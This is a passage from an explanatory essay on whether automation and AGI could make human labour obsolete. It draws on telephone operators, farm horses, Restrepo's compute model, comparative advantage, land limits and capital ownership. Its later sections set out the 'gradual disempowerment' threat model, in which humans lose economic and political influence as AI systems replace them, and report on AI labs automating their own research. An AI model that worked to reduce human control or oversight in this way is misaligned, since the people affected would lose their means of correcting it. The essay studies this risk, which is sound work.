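The existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next, using family trees to follow women who changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had.

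A US Women's Bureau survey, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, traced 78 displaced operators a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, leaving about a third without a new job. Many of the 78 had been out of work for a while, and many of those with new jobs earned less. In Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, Feigenbaum recalls that an Indianapolis newspaper reassured readers in 1925 that 25 of the city's 250 operators would soon be married.

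The results for the two groups are compatible, because a city can have as many jobs as before even if the women who lost theirs never fully recover. People who say that workers have always adapted to machines are usually describing the later group.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

To help explain why the later group found work, Feigenbaum and Gross use a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The model treats production as a list of tasks instead of a mixture of labour and machines. Each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever can do it more cheaply. Automation means that machines take over some of the tasks.

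Suppose there are 100 tasks and the economy spends the same amount on each. People do 60 of them, so they receive 60% of income. Three things can then happen to their wages:

- Displacement. Machines take over ten of the tasks people did, so people now receive 50% of income. If total output stayed the same, the average wage would fall by a sixth.
- Productivity gains. Employers switch to machines because they are cheaper, so the economy can produce more, and spending on the other tasks rises too. If output rises by 10%, the average wage is still about 8% lower than before. If output rises by 30%, the wage is about 8% higher. The break-even point is a rise of 20%.
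- New tasks. Suppose ten new tasks that people do better than machines replace ten old tasks that machines did. People are back to 60 tasks and 60% of income. With output up by 10%, their wage is then 10% higher than it was at the start.

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker is bad for wages because it displaces people without adding much to output. Dial switching seems to have been an example. It did little to lower the price or improve the quality of telephone service, so Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that productivity gains created the jobs in typing and catering.

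An explanation based on new tasks fits the evidence better. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Secretarial work was not new, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) note in an earlier version of the paper, but businesses found new uses for it once many young women were available to do it. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts this, because plentiful labour gives employers a reason to look for tasks that people can do. The evidence is indirect, though, since Feigenbaum and Gross reached this explanation largely by ruling out others.

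About 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940, such as web design. David Autor and three co-authors reached this estimate in research published in 2024 by comparing the job titles that the US Census Bureau has listed over the years.

The figure makes it hard to argue that people must run out of work as today's jobs disappear. But it doesn't show that the people who lost old jobs got the new ones, or that new work must always go to people. In the model, a new task raises wages only if people do it better or more cheaply than machines. Autor and his co-authors also found signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more since 1980 than in the forty years before.

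### What happened to horses

Ricardo's chapter includes a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that the food for fifty of them would be better used to feed horses. He buys the horses and dismisses the fifty men. A century later, American farmers replaced their horses with tractors. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Leontief used the example of those farm horses to illustrate what might happen to workers.

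Until about 1900, anyone studying horse employment would have been optimistic about horses' prospects. A horse can pull about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, so when England built its canals, some people expected far less work for horses. But cheap transport led people to send far more goods. Railways seemed a greater threat to horses' jobs. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830, before the railway opened, to one in 1833. Yet passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay that collects these figures, treats the station traffic as new work that the railways created.

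In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and peaked in the 1910s. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that cars, lorries and tractors then took over most of what horses did, and that only about three million horses and mules were left by 1960. Railways had replaced horses on long journeys but still needed them for short ones. Engines small enough for cars and tractors could replace horses on both kinds of journey and in ploughing.

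Some economists answer that displaced workers will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task for which they give up less other work than a machine would. Horses had a comparative advantage too, but it didn't guarantee that their work would cover their keep. In the essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 tons over a mile, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 tons over the same distance. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up hauling 5 tons and the tractor gives up hauling 10. A farmer who has both should therefore let the horse plough, since each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 more tons. But if hauling those 10 tons earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

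Tractors also made feed cheaper. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline of the horse but did not stop it. In a discussion below the essay, its author suggests that a horse's other costs, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, fell much less. The author concedes that this weakens the comparison with people, because advanced AI might make nearly everything a person needs cheaper, so that a very low wage would buy more.

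Leontief noticed that ordinary statistics would have hidden farms' declining need for horses. If a farm's harvest stays the same while it uses fewer horses, the harvest per horse rises, and the horses look more productive. Similarly, output per switchboard operator is highest when only one operator is left. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that an economy still depends on its workers.

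The number of horses fell largely because farmers bred fewer. In 1940, for example, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, but inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000 of them. Many farmers kept old animals after buying a tractor. The case of the telephone operators was different, because later generations of young women existed whether or not anyone had work for them, and employers found uses for them.

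### How people differ from horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Leontief's prediction that the role of humans as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish in the same way" as the role of horses, which had first shrunk and then disappeared. But Leontief wrote in 1979 that people, unlike horses, can reason and, in a democracy, vote. When he wrote about the subject in 1982, American unemployment was above 10%, and he thought it was rising from one business cycle to the next. That near-term worry proved wrong, and unemployment has since been 5.5% or lower several times. People have so far avoided the horse's fate, and Leontief's critics offer several reasons why they might continue to do so.

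One advantage people had over horses was that they could learn new kinds of work. Horses took on new jobs too, but nearly all of these involved pulling or carrying something, while a farm labourer's daughter could learn to type. Still, learning a trade earns a person a living only if no machine does the work for less than that person needs to live on.

Another reply is that people are the customers, and their wants have no limit. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject the usual version of this argument, because Americans have wanted more and more transport for a century and that did not keep horses in work. They prefer a version in which customers want a human being for some services, such as a good teacher or a barman who knows them. Horses have similar jobs in racing and pony rides, but these employ far fewer animals than farms once did. How much work this taste would support depends on what people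 will pay for and whether they have any income to pay with, which would have to come from another source if they had no wages.

That money could come from ownership. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, and Leontief's Iowa family lived well on what its machines earned. People as a group own all private wealth, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has owned almost nothing in every known society, generally little more than 5% of total wealth. Most people could therefore live on capital only if somebody gave them capital or a share of what it earns.

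Voters could bring this about. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a public fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Alaskans approved the fund by two to one in a referendum. Leontief wanted government to supplement wages through the tax and benefit system, and to shorten the working week so that more people could share the jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people who are angry enough can revolt, as English farm labourers did in 1830 when they smashed threshing machines.

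Owning property and voting could still protect people whose labour was worth nothing, because both depend on law and politics instead of productivity. A shareholder gets her dividend even if she has never worked, provided the courts enforce her claim, and a voter can demand a pension if the government has to take notice of votes. Horses have neither right because the law gives them none, and people could lose theirs if laws or governments changed. Learning new work protects people through the market, without anyone's permission, but only while there is work they can do at a wage they can live on.

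### What let most people recover

Most displaced people, or at least their children, recovered through work and not through dividends. Three conditions made this possible.

People could find other work only if machines left some tasks to them. Machines took over spinning but not weaving, and switchboards but not typing. It also mattered whether the remaining tasks were nearby, whether employers wanted more of them done, and whether those employers would hire the people who needed work. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women did worse where dial service arrived during the Great Depression, and in cities dominated by manufacturing, which offered them fewer alternatives.

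People also needed time. Inventors had automatic switches in the 1880s, but AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s, and the process took nearly a century, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). Delay helps the young most, because they can choose another trade before they have spent years in the old one. A forty-year-old weaver in 1814 had five years to find other work before his income halved. But time is of little use without other tasks to move to. Horses had none, though their replacement took decades and most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor as late as 1940.

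Finally, the machines could not learn the new work. A power loom could weave but could not do a clerk's job, so employers had to hire people for new tasks. Even the old tasks needed people to run the machines, as Ricardo said. In Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, the economist Brad DeLong explains that every earlier source of power, from the horse to the jet engine, needed something to control it, and human brains were far better at this than anything else. More machines therefore created more mental work, even as they reduced the value of muscle. Similarly, in *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income* (1983), Leontief attributed the wide distribution of income in the nineteenth century to technology that made labour more important in production.

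Horses lacked this protection. The tractor could not learn either, but engineers could redesign it for one task after another. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops, so farmers still needed horses for weeding. The Farmall, a smaller tractor that went on sale in 1924, could do both.

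## Would machines that can do all work be different in kind?

The Farmall could plough and weed, but nobody could teach it to keep the farm's accounts. AGI could do the accounts too, by definition, along with any new kind of work that people thought of later. This is why Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, thinks that AGI may break with the experience of the past two centuries. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

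1. Earlier machines left some tasks that only people could do, and displaced workers or their children moved into those tasks.
2. AGI could do these tasks too, including new ones.
3. Copies of AGI would keep getting cheaper, without limit.
4. So there would be no refuge, meaning no task in which a person could still earn a living.

The histories of the spinners and the telephone operators support the first premise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) add a reason to think it holds generally: inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Inventors would therefore concentrate on the robots. Instead, they have concentrated on labour, which suggests that machines could not yet stand in for people.

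The second premise is partly a definition and partly a forecast. AGI could do any new task by definition, but the definition doesn't show that anybody will build AGI. Some work may also be impossible for any machine to do because customers are paying for a human being. In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what people pay to watch.

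Taken literally, the third premise is false. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialised chips that run AI have improved for longer, but they are subject to the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, but algorithms have theoretical limits too.

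There is also an economic limit to how far the price of human work can fall. If an hour of computing can produce a sack of potatoes, its owner won't sell that hour for less than a sack of potatoes. A machine that makes useful things therefore always has a price above zero, measured in the goods it can make. A person who does the same work could also charge something for it, and the conclusion depends on how much.

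### Restrepo's economy

Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, works out what people would earn in such an economy. He assumes that each kind of work a person does can be done with some finite amount of computing resources, or compute, by controlling a robot if the work is physical. He also assumes that the total amount of compute grows without limit. Automation is then possible everywhere but not always worthwhile, because a firm that uses compute for one job can't use it for another.

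He calls work that is inessential to growth "supplementary". Work is a "bottleneck" if output can't grow without limit unless the amount or price of that work does too. He suggests that bottlenecks may include food and energy production, infrastructure, logistics, science and national security.

A small invented economy shows how his results come about. It has 100 workers and two kinds of work, farming and building, both of which are bottlenecks. Each worker can do one unit of either, and output is √(F × B), where F is the amount of farming and B the amount of building. With no machines, 50 people farm and 50 build, output is 50, and everyone earns 0.5. Building is harder to automate, so replacing a worker takes 4 units of compute in building and 1 in farming.

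| Compute and what it can do | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost if all workers vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 40,000 units, farming only | 2,000 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 40,000 units, farming and building | 10,100 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4,000,000 units, farming and building | 1,000,100 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the second row, machines do all the farming and all 100 people build houses. Food is plentiful and houses are scarce, so builders earn twenty times what they earned without machines. A unit of compute earns only 0.025.

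Then engineers learn how to automate building. The 4 units of compute that replace a builder cost 0.1 in total, while the builder costs 10, so firms start using machines for building too. Restrepo proves that every bottleneck is eventually automated. If one were left to people alone, the economy would become increasingly lopsided, and the price of that work would rise until automating it was worthwhile.

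Once machines can both farm and build, a builder is worth 4 units of compute, because that is how much she frees for other uses. The economy behaves as if it had 40,000 + 4 × 100 = 40,400 units of compute. It uses half of them for 20,200 units of farming and the other half for 5,050 units of building, producing an output of 10,100. Each unit of compute adds 0.25 to output, so each builder adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 and earns a wage of 1.

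Once machines can do all work, output becomes linear in compute and labour, so people and machines add to a total instead of multiplying each other's contributions. Restrepo shows that this follows whatever formula the economy started with, as long as it has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Wages settle at the value of the compute that would reproduce the work. With a hundred times as much compute, output is about a hundred times larger, but the wage is unchanged. The labour share tends to zero because output keeps growing after total wages have stopped.

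Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21 and might one day perform 10^54. At 10^54, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. But that may be far off, because today's computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match everybody's, unless AI can do human work with far fewer operations than a brain uses.

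Some supplementary work may stay with people. Suppose pottery is supplementary and replacing a potter would take compute worth 1. As long as potters earn less than 1, nobody has a reason to automate pottery, but their pay can't rise above 1 either. Restrepo says such work stays human because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, is therefore less comforting than it sounds, because the jobs "not worth the trouble" of automating may be ones in which people have become cheap to employ.

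Restrepo writes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them". In his model there is always a wage at which a firm would hire a person, so human labor never becomes entirely obsolete. But there was also a price at which farmers would have kept using horses, and it was less than the cost of feeding and housing them. Whether people become obsolete in practice depends on whether they can live on the wage at which they can compete with machines.

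### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose two of the 100 workers leave to work as people did before AGI, one farming and one building. Together they produce 1, or 0.5 each. If the new economy had been paying them only 0.3 each, it would lose 0.6 of output when they left, and total output would rise by 0.4. A competitive economy would already have made any change that raises total output, so the average wage can't be below 0.5.

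In this proof, "before AGI" means an economy with no compute. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that moving from partial to full automation might not benefit workers. The table supports their objection. A worker's pay rises from 0.5 in the first row to 10 in the second, then falls to 1 in the third, so she ends up better off than in the first row but loses nine-tenths of what she earned in the second.

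Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such a fall. If compute is plentiful and algorithms limit automation, people lose their premium suddenly, when machines take over the last task that needed their skill. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. In the example, if engineers had known from the start how to automate building, the wage would have risen slowly from 0.5 to 1 and stopped there, without ever reaching 10.

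The proof also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the two who leave need land, they have to outbid anyone who wants it for machines. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AGI might also expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents combined would still rise, which helps people who own land.

Thompson and colleagues have other doubts about the model. Rare earth minerals could limit growth however good AI became. People also spend more on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, so an economy with twice as much of everything might not be worth twice as much to them. But their point about athletes offers limited reassurance about people's economic position, because they also show that growth could continue without limit even if machines could do only some kinds of work, provided those were enough for output to expand. Athletes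 might therefore keep their jobs in an economy whose growth no longer depended on human work.

They also think the transition could be slow, because AI still costs far more than people for many tasks it can do. According to a study they cite, employing people for visual tasks, such as inspecting products, would make sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They gave ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, as an example of a field where far more spending on computing had brought little progress. The best AI had scored 16% on it, while people averaged 62%. That example dated quickly, as the best score on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, rose from 0.5% at its launch in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's like-for-like comparison. Still, a high score is weak evidence that a firm would save money by replacing anyone.

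### Comparative advantage

The best-known reply to the no-refuge argument relies on comparative advantage. Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that, because of it, most people could have well-paid jobs even if machines become better than people at everything.

In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 worth of medical appointments in an hour, or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor can produce $200 worth of appointments. Suppose she could also produce $50 worth of engineering. If the AI does the engineering and she sees the patients, they produce $2,200 together. If they swap jobs, they produce $1,050. The AI is five times better at medicine, but it still makes sense to employ her as a doctor, because the AI gives up $2 of engineering for each dollar's worth of medicine it produces, while she gives up only 25 cents.

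The example shows why somebody would hire her, but she can't earn more than the $200 she produces. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out more generally that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

Smith's critics often argue that compute will become so abundant that none of this matters. He answers that abundant AI would make society richer, and a richer society would spend more on AI's most valuable uses, so the cost of diverting AI to anything else would rise without limit. In Restrepo's model, total output does rise without limit, but the value of a unit of compute levels off. Firms would carry out the most valuable engineering projects first, so at some point another hour of compute would earn less than $1,000 in engineering. Its owner would then use it for medicine instead, in direct competition with the doctor. Since she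 does a fifth as much in an hour, she would earn a fifth as much as the compute, or $20 if its earnings fell to $100 an hour.

Restrepo adds that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise completely. In his model, AGI plays the role of a very large country trading with a very small one. The large country may produce both goods, in which case its costs set the prices.

Smith is right about the period before machines can do everything. Builders in the second row of the table grow richer as compute grows, because houses stay scarce. Smith himself describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages stay high as long as only people can do some of the tasks. When machines take over the last of those tasks in the model, wages fall sharply, though not to zero.

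### When land and energy run short

Smith says his own argument can fail if AI competes with people for the same resources. Comparative advantage protects people if AI is limited by something only AI uses, such as chips, but data centres also use energy and land, which people need too. If the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy far enough, other people might be unable to afford fuel or even food. Something similar has happened with water from the Colorado River, most of which goes to agribusiness while households nearby sometimes run short.

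In the introduction to a later repost, Smith says his essay amounts to a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much energy and land. He expects governments to act before people starve. He also thinks chips may remain a tighter limit than energy, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

Barnett thinks land and energy will matter more in the end. He adds land to a Cobb-Douglas-style formula: Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. If AGI can do everything a worker can, each copy counts as extra labour. Suppose that labour and capital both grow by a factor of m while land and technology stay the same. Output then grows by a factor of only m^(1−c), which is less than m, so the wage falls to m^(−c) times its earlier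 level.

How much this matters depends on c, which is also land's share of income. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income. If c is 0.05 and labour and capital grow a million-fold, the wage falls by half, and a doubling of A would make up for it. If c were one third, the same growth would cut the wage to 1% of its original level. Land and energy are therefore a modest threat to wages at today's shares. But Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to rise eventually, perhaps towards 100% if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. They think this may take a long time.

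Barnett agrees that better technology could keep wages up for many years, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more copies of AGI would push wages down, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

In those days wages had a lower limit. If they stayed below subsistence, people died, and the survivors' labour became scarcer, which pushed wages back up. If AGI could replace workers, their deaths would not make labour scarce. The lower limit would then be the cost of running an AGI, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

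Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years of his writing, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These are personal judgements, not results of the formula. He doesn't predict that people will starve, because they could live on investments, welfare payments or charity. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare, though he doesn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

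### Work that people want from people

All of these wage calculations treat a person and a machine as interchangeable once they do the same job. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies that "humans want humans". He expects people to prefer human lovers to robots, and to impress those lovers with gifts made by people. He points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% do now, and that nobody in 1810 could have imagined a professional podcaster. But podcasting became a job when no machine could do it, so the example is weak evidence about AGI unless audiences insist on a human voice.

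In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives an economic account of why people might still pay for human work even if machines could do it. He uses the term "relational sector" for work whose value depends partly on a person doing it, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. As AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, he expects people to spend the savings on relational work. Starbucks tried running its cafés with more machines and fewer staff, decided that this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

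Imas also cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of past shifts in spending and work between sectors to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to changing prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but 21% to the value of one made by AI.

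The experiment supports Imas on art, where much of the value comes from rarity. It doesn't show that a patient would pay a nurse's wage to avoid a machine that nursed just as well. Restrepo doubts that many people would. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available and as good as the best human therapists, and asks who would still insist on a human.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that rich people have spent more than others on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers, because inventors have kept coming up with other things to buy. Imas replies in the thread that performers are too narrow an example, because the relational sector also includes education, care and hospitality. In his essay, he had estimated that nearly 50 million Americans work in that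 sector. But that figure covers whole industries, and much of what teachers and hotel staff do, such as marking tests and changing sheets, is work that nobody specifically wants a human to do.

Even if Imas is right, growth might not depend on the people in these jobs. He concedes that labour's share of income may shrink, and Restrepo lists hospitality and live performance as work that is probably supplementary. If a country had the same number of waiters for a century, diners would still value them, but its laboratories and power stations could keep expanding without more waiters.

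The taste for human work could even let pay rise along with output. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls goods "human-intrinsic" if a person's involvement is part of what they are, and argues that because of such goods, robots outnumbering people isn't enough to conclude that robots' owners will earn nearly everything. Pay could keep up if buyers spent an ever larger part of their budgets on human-intrinsic goods as machine-made goods became plentiful, but not if they came to accept machine-made alternatives. Imas and Trammell disagree about which is more likely, and experiments with art prints can't settle it.

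Somebody also has to pay the waiter. Waiters can't live by serving only each other, because they all need food and housing, and the owners of machines and land will want something in return for those. If there are few owners, they can eat only so many dinners, which limits how much work they can give waiters.

### Capital that can replace workers

Trammell and Patel examine who owns the machines. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labour mostly complemented each other, as hammers and hands do: a person with two hands has little use for a third hammer. When the rich accumulated more machines, the return on each machine fell and wages rose, which limited inequality from this source. The finding that capital does not easily replace labour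 held up well in a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, at least for the United States.

If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, an additional robot stays useful no matter how many there already are. The owners' share of income then rises towards 100%.

Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution are well below the level this would require. Trammell and Patel accept this for the past but expect full automation to raise the elasticity. They define full automation as abundant capital and machines that can produce every good or a close substitute for it. They allow that some people might still work, possibly for high wages.

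Incomes would come to depend mainly on who owned capital at the start. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, could stop inequality from becoming extreme. They admit this would be hard to enforce because owners can move new investment abroad.

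Ben Thompson answers in Stratechery that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the robots. He also finds it odd to assume that humans would still control such capable machines and that property law would stay the same. His first answer assumes that owners or governments would share what the robots make. The rice family did share, but its members were relatives. His second answer is a reason to distrust any forecast about inheritance and tax in such a world, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

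### The evidence in late 2026

No existing system can do all economically valuable work. AI research provides the most direct evidence on the second premise. It is new work that calls for judgement, and machines would have to take it over to improve without people.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the ratings come from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still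 needed human intervention.

Both companies are describing their own products. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran an independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which AI agents worked on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure how good AI is at research in general, but they suggest that writing the code and judging the science are separate abilities, and that a company whose AI writes a large share of its code may still need its researchers. None of this evidence covers nursing, plumbing or other physical work.

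In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They don't find widespread displacement across the workforce.

The gap among young workers is what one would expect if firms were using AI instead of hiring beginners, but a hiring slump with other causes could also affect some of these occupations more than others. Even if AI caused the whole gap, this would be displacement from particular jobs. When the telephone exchanges stopped hiring young women, those women found work as typists and waitresses. A gap in the exposed jobs doesn't show whether young people today are finding work elsewhere.

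Overall unemployment is just as hard to interpret. High unemployment might mean that people were losing jobs faster than they could find new ones, as Keynes described, and that plenty of work would still follow. Low unemployment would be expected if people were still needed for important tasks, but it doesn't show how long they will be needed. In the invented economy, builders have full employment and their highest pay in the second row, just before machines can build. The number of American horses also peaked shortly before tractors and lorries replaced most of them.

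A more informative test would follow people after AI has taken over their occupation, as Feigenbaum and Gross followed the operators, and check whether firms give newly invented tasks to people or to machines. If displaced workers kept finding jobs at similar pay, the first premise would still hold. If firms gave new tasks to machines from the start, and pay in one occupation after another fell towards the cost of compute that could do the same work, that would be evidence of general obsolescence.

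## Does being needed give people political power?

A society in which machines did all the work would have plenty to share, so falling wages need not leave anyone hungry. The government could tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income. But somebody would have to make the government do this, and some writers think ordinary people have been able to make demands of governments only because governments needed them. If these writers are right, general obsolescence would take away both people's wages and their means of demanding anything in return.

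### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest version of this view. The paper uses the term to mean that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them step by step, without AI seizing power. This could happen even if the AI systems do exactly what their users ask.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is a by-product of being needed. A factory owner has to pay workers enough to live on if he wants them to keep working, and a general can't let his soldiers' families starve. They think people underrate the second kind because no society has ever been without it.

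Being needed may give people influence over the economy, culture and politics. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and most consumers earn their money by working, so firms make what people want and can pay for. Customs and beliefs have needed living people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear. States have relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they may refuse an order. A state that taxed AI companies and ran automated security forces would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought.

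Losses in one system would speed up losses in the others. Suppose wages collapse and people turn to the state for an income. The state would gain power over them, because they would depend on its payments and it would no longer depend on their taxes. Meanwhile, AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and winning over the public. Firms and states that kept people in charge out of principle would fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

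In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud said, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because free and educated people made those states rich. He would not be very afraid of a government of machines if it needed people, and he would fear a human dictator who needed no citizens much more.

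Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, had reached a similar conclusion about elections. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. To explain the change, he draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and a lot to fear from rebels. Industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters and more to fear from rebels. Peasants can divide up a landowner's estate and farm the pieces, but nobody can usefully divide a car factory, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from schools, which the landed gentry had no use for. Cities and mass armies brought together large numbers of people who could revolt.

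Garfinkel expects automation to undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, machines might break up protests, and voters who lived on welfare could demand far more of the owners' wealth than wage earners do. He warns that theories of democratisation are hard to confirm and that this one neglects culture. Still, he would bet against democracy in the long run. Von Knebel (2026) similarly argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last.

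Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the danger but says that ordinary people already have little effective influence. He also doubts that paying taxes matters much to representation, and mentions the 47% of Americans who, Mitt Romney said in 2012, paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks the influence people do have depends on what they could do if the authorities ignored them, including rebelling or not turning up for work.

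This is not reassuring, because if elections have given people little control, something else must explain why many governments treat them tolerably well. Duvenaud also thinks popular control is weak, which is partly why he worries about losing the dependence of governments on people that supports it. But he and his colleagues still have to show that this dependence is what led governments to treat people tolerably well.

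### Four combinations

One way to test whether being needed gives people political power is to look for people who had one without the other. In this table, people are "needed" if withdrawing their work would hurt someone powerful, and "powerful" if they can get institutions to change course.

| | Powerful | Powerless |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | Striking industrial workers | Slaves and serfs |
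| **Not needed** | Pensioners and landlords | Stateless people in camps |

Kulveit and colleagues have striking workers in mind. In early 1974, British power stations ran mostly on coal. When the miners refused to dig it, the government put industry on a three-day week, called an election and lost. Ten years later, another government had built up large stocks of coal before the miners went on strike. They struck for a year and lost. Their work was much the same as before, but the government could do without it for longer.

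Slaves and serfs show that being needed is not enough to give people political power. The sugar planters of the Caribbean could not have produced sugar without slaves, yet many worked them to death. They treated each slave as replaceable because it was cheap to buy more people from the slave traders. Slaves could gain power from being needed only when they had a chance to withdraw their labor. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands fled to the Union lines, which W. E. B. Du Bois later called a general strike, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army.

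Slavery also shows how bad life can get for people who are needed. Duvenaud argues that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people, and he mentions Cambodia as perhaps the most extreme case. By most estimates, the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodians in under four years, while relying on the survivors to grow rice. If a government's dependence on its people limits its cruelty, the limit still allows deaths on this scale.

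Pensioners and landlords show that a group can have power without being useful. Few governments dare to cut pensions, and a landlord can collect rent without working. But both groups rely on people who are still needed, such as the workers whose taxes fund pensions and the bailiffs who evict tenants, so these examples are weak evidence about a world in which nobody is needed.

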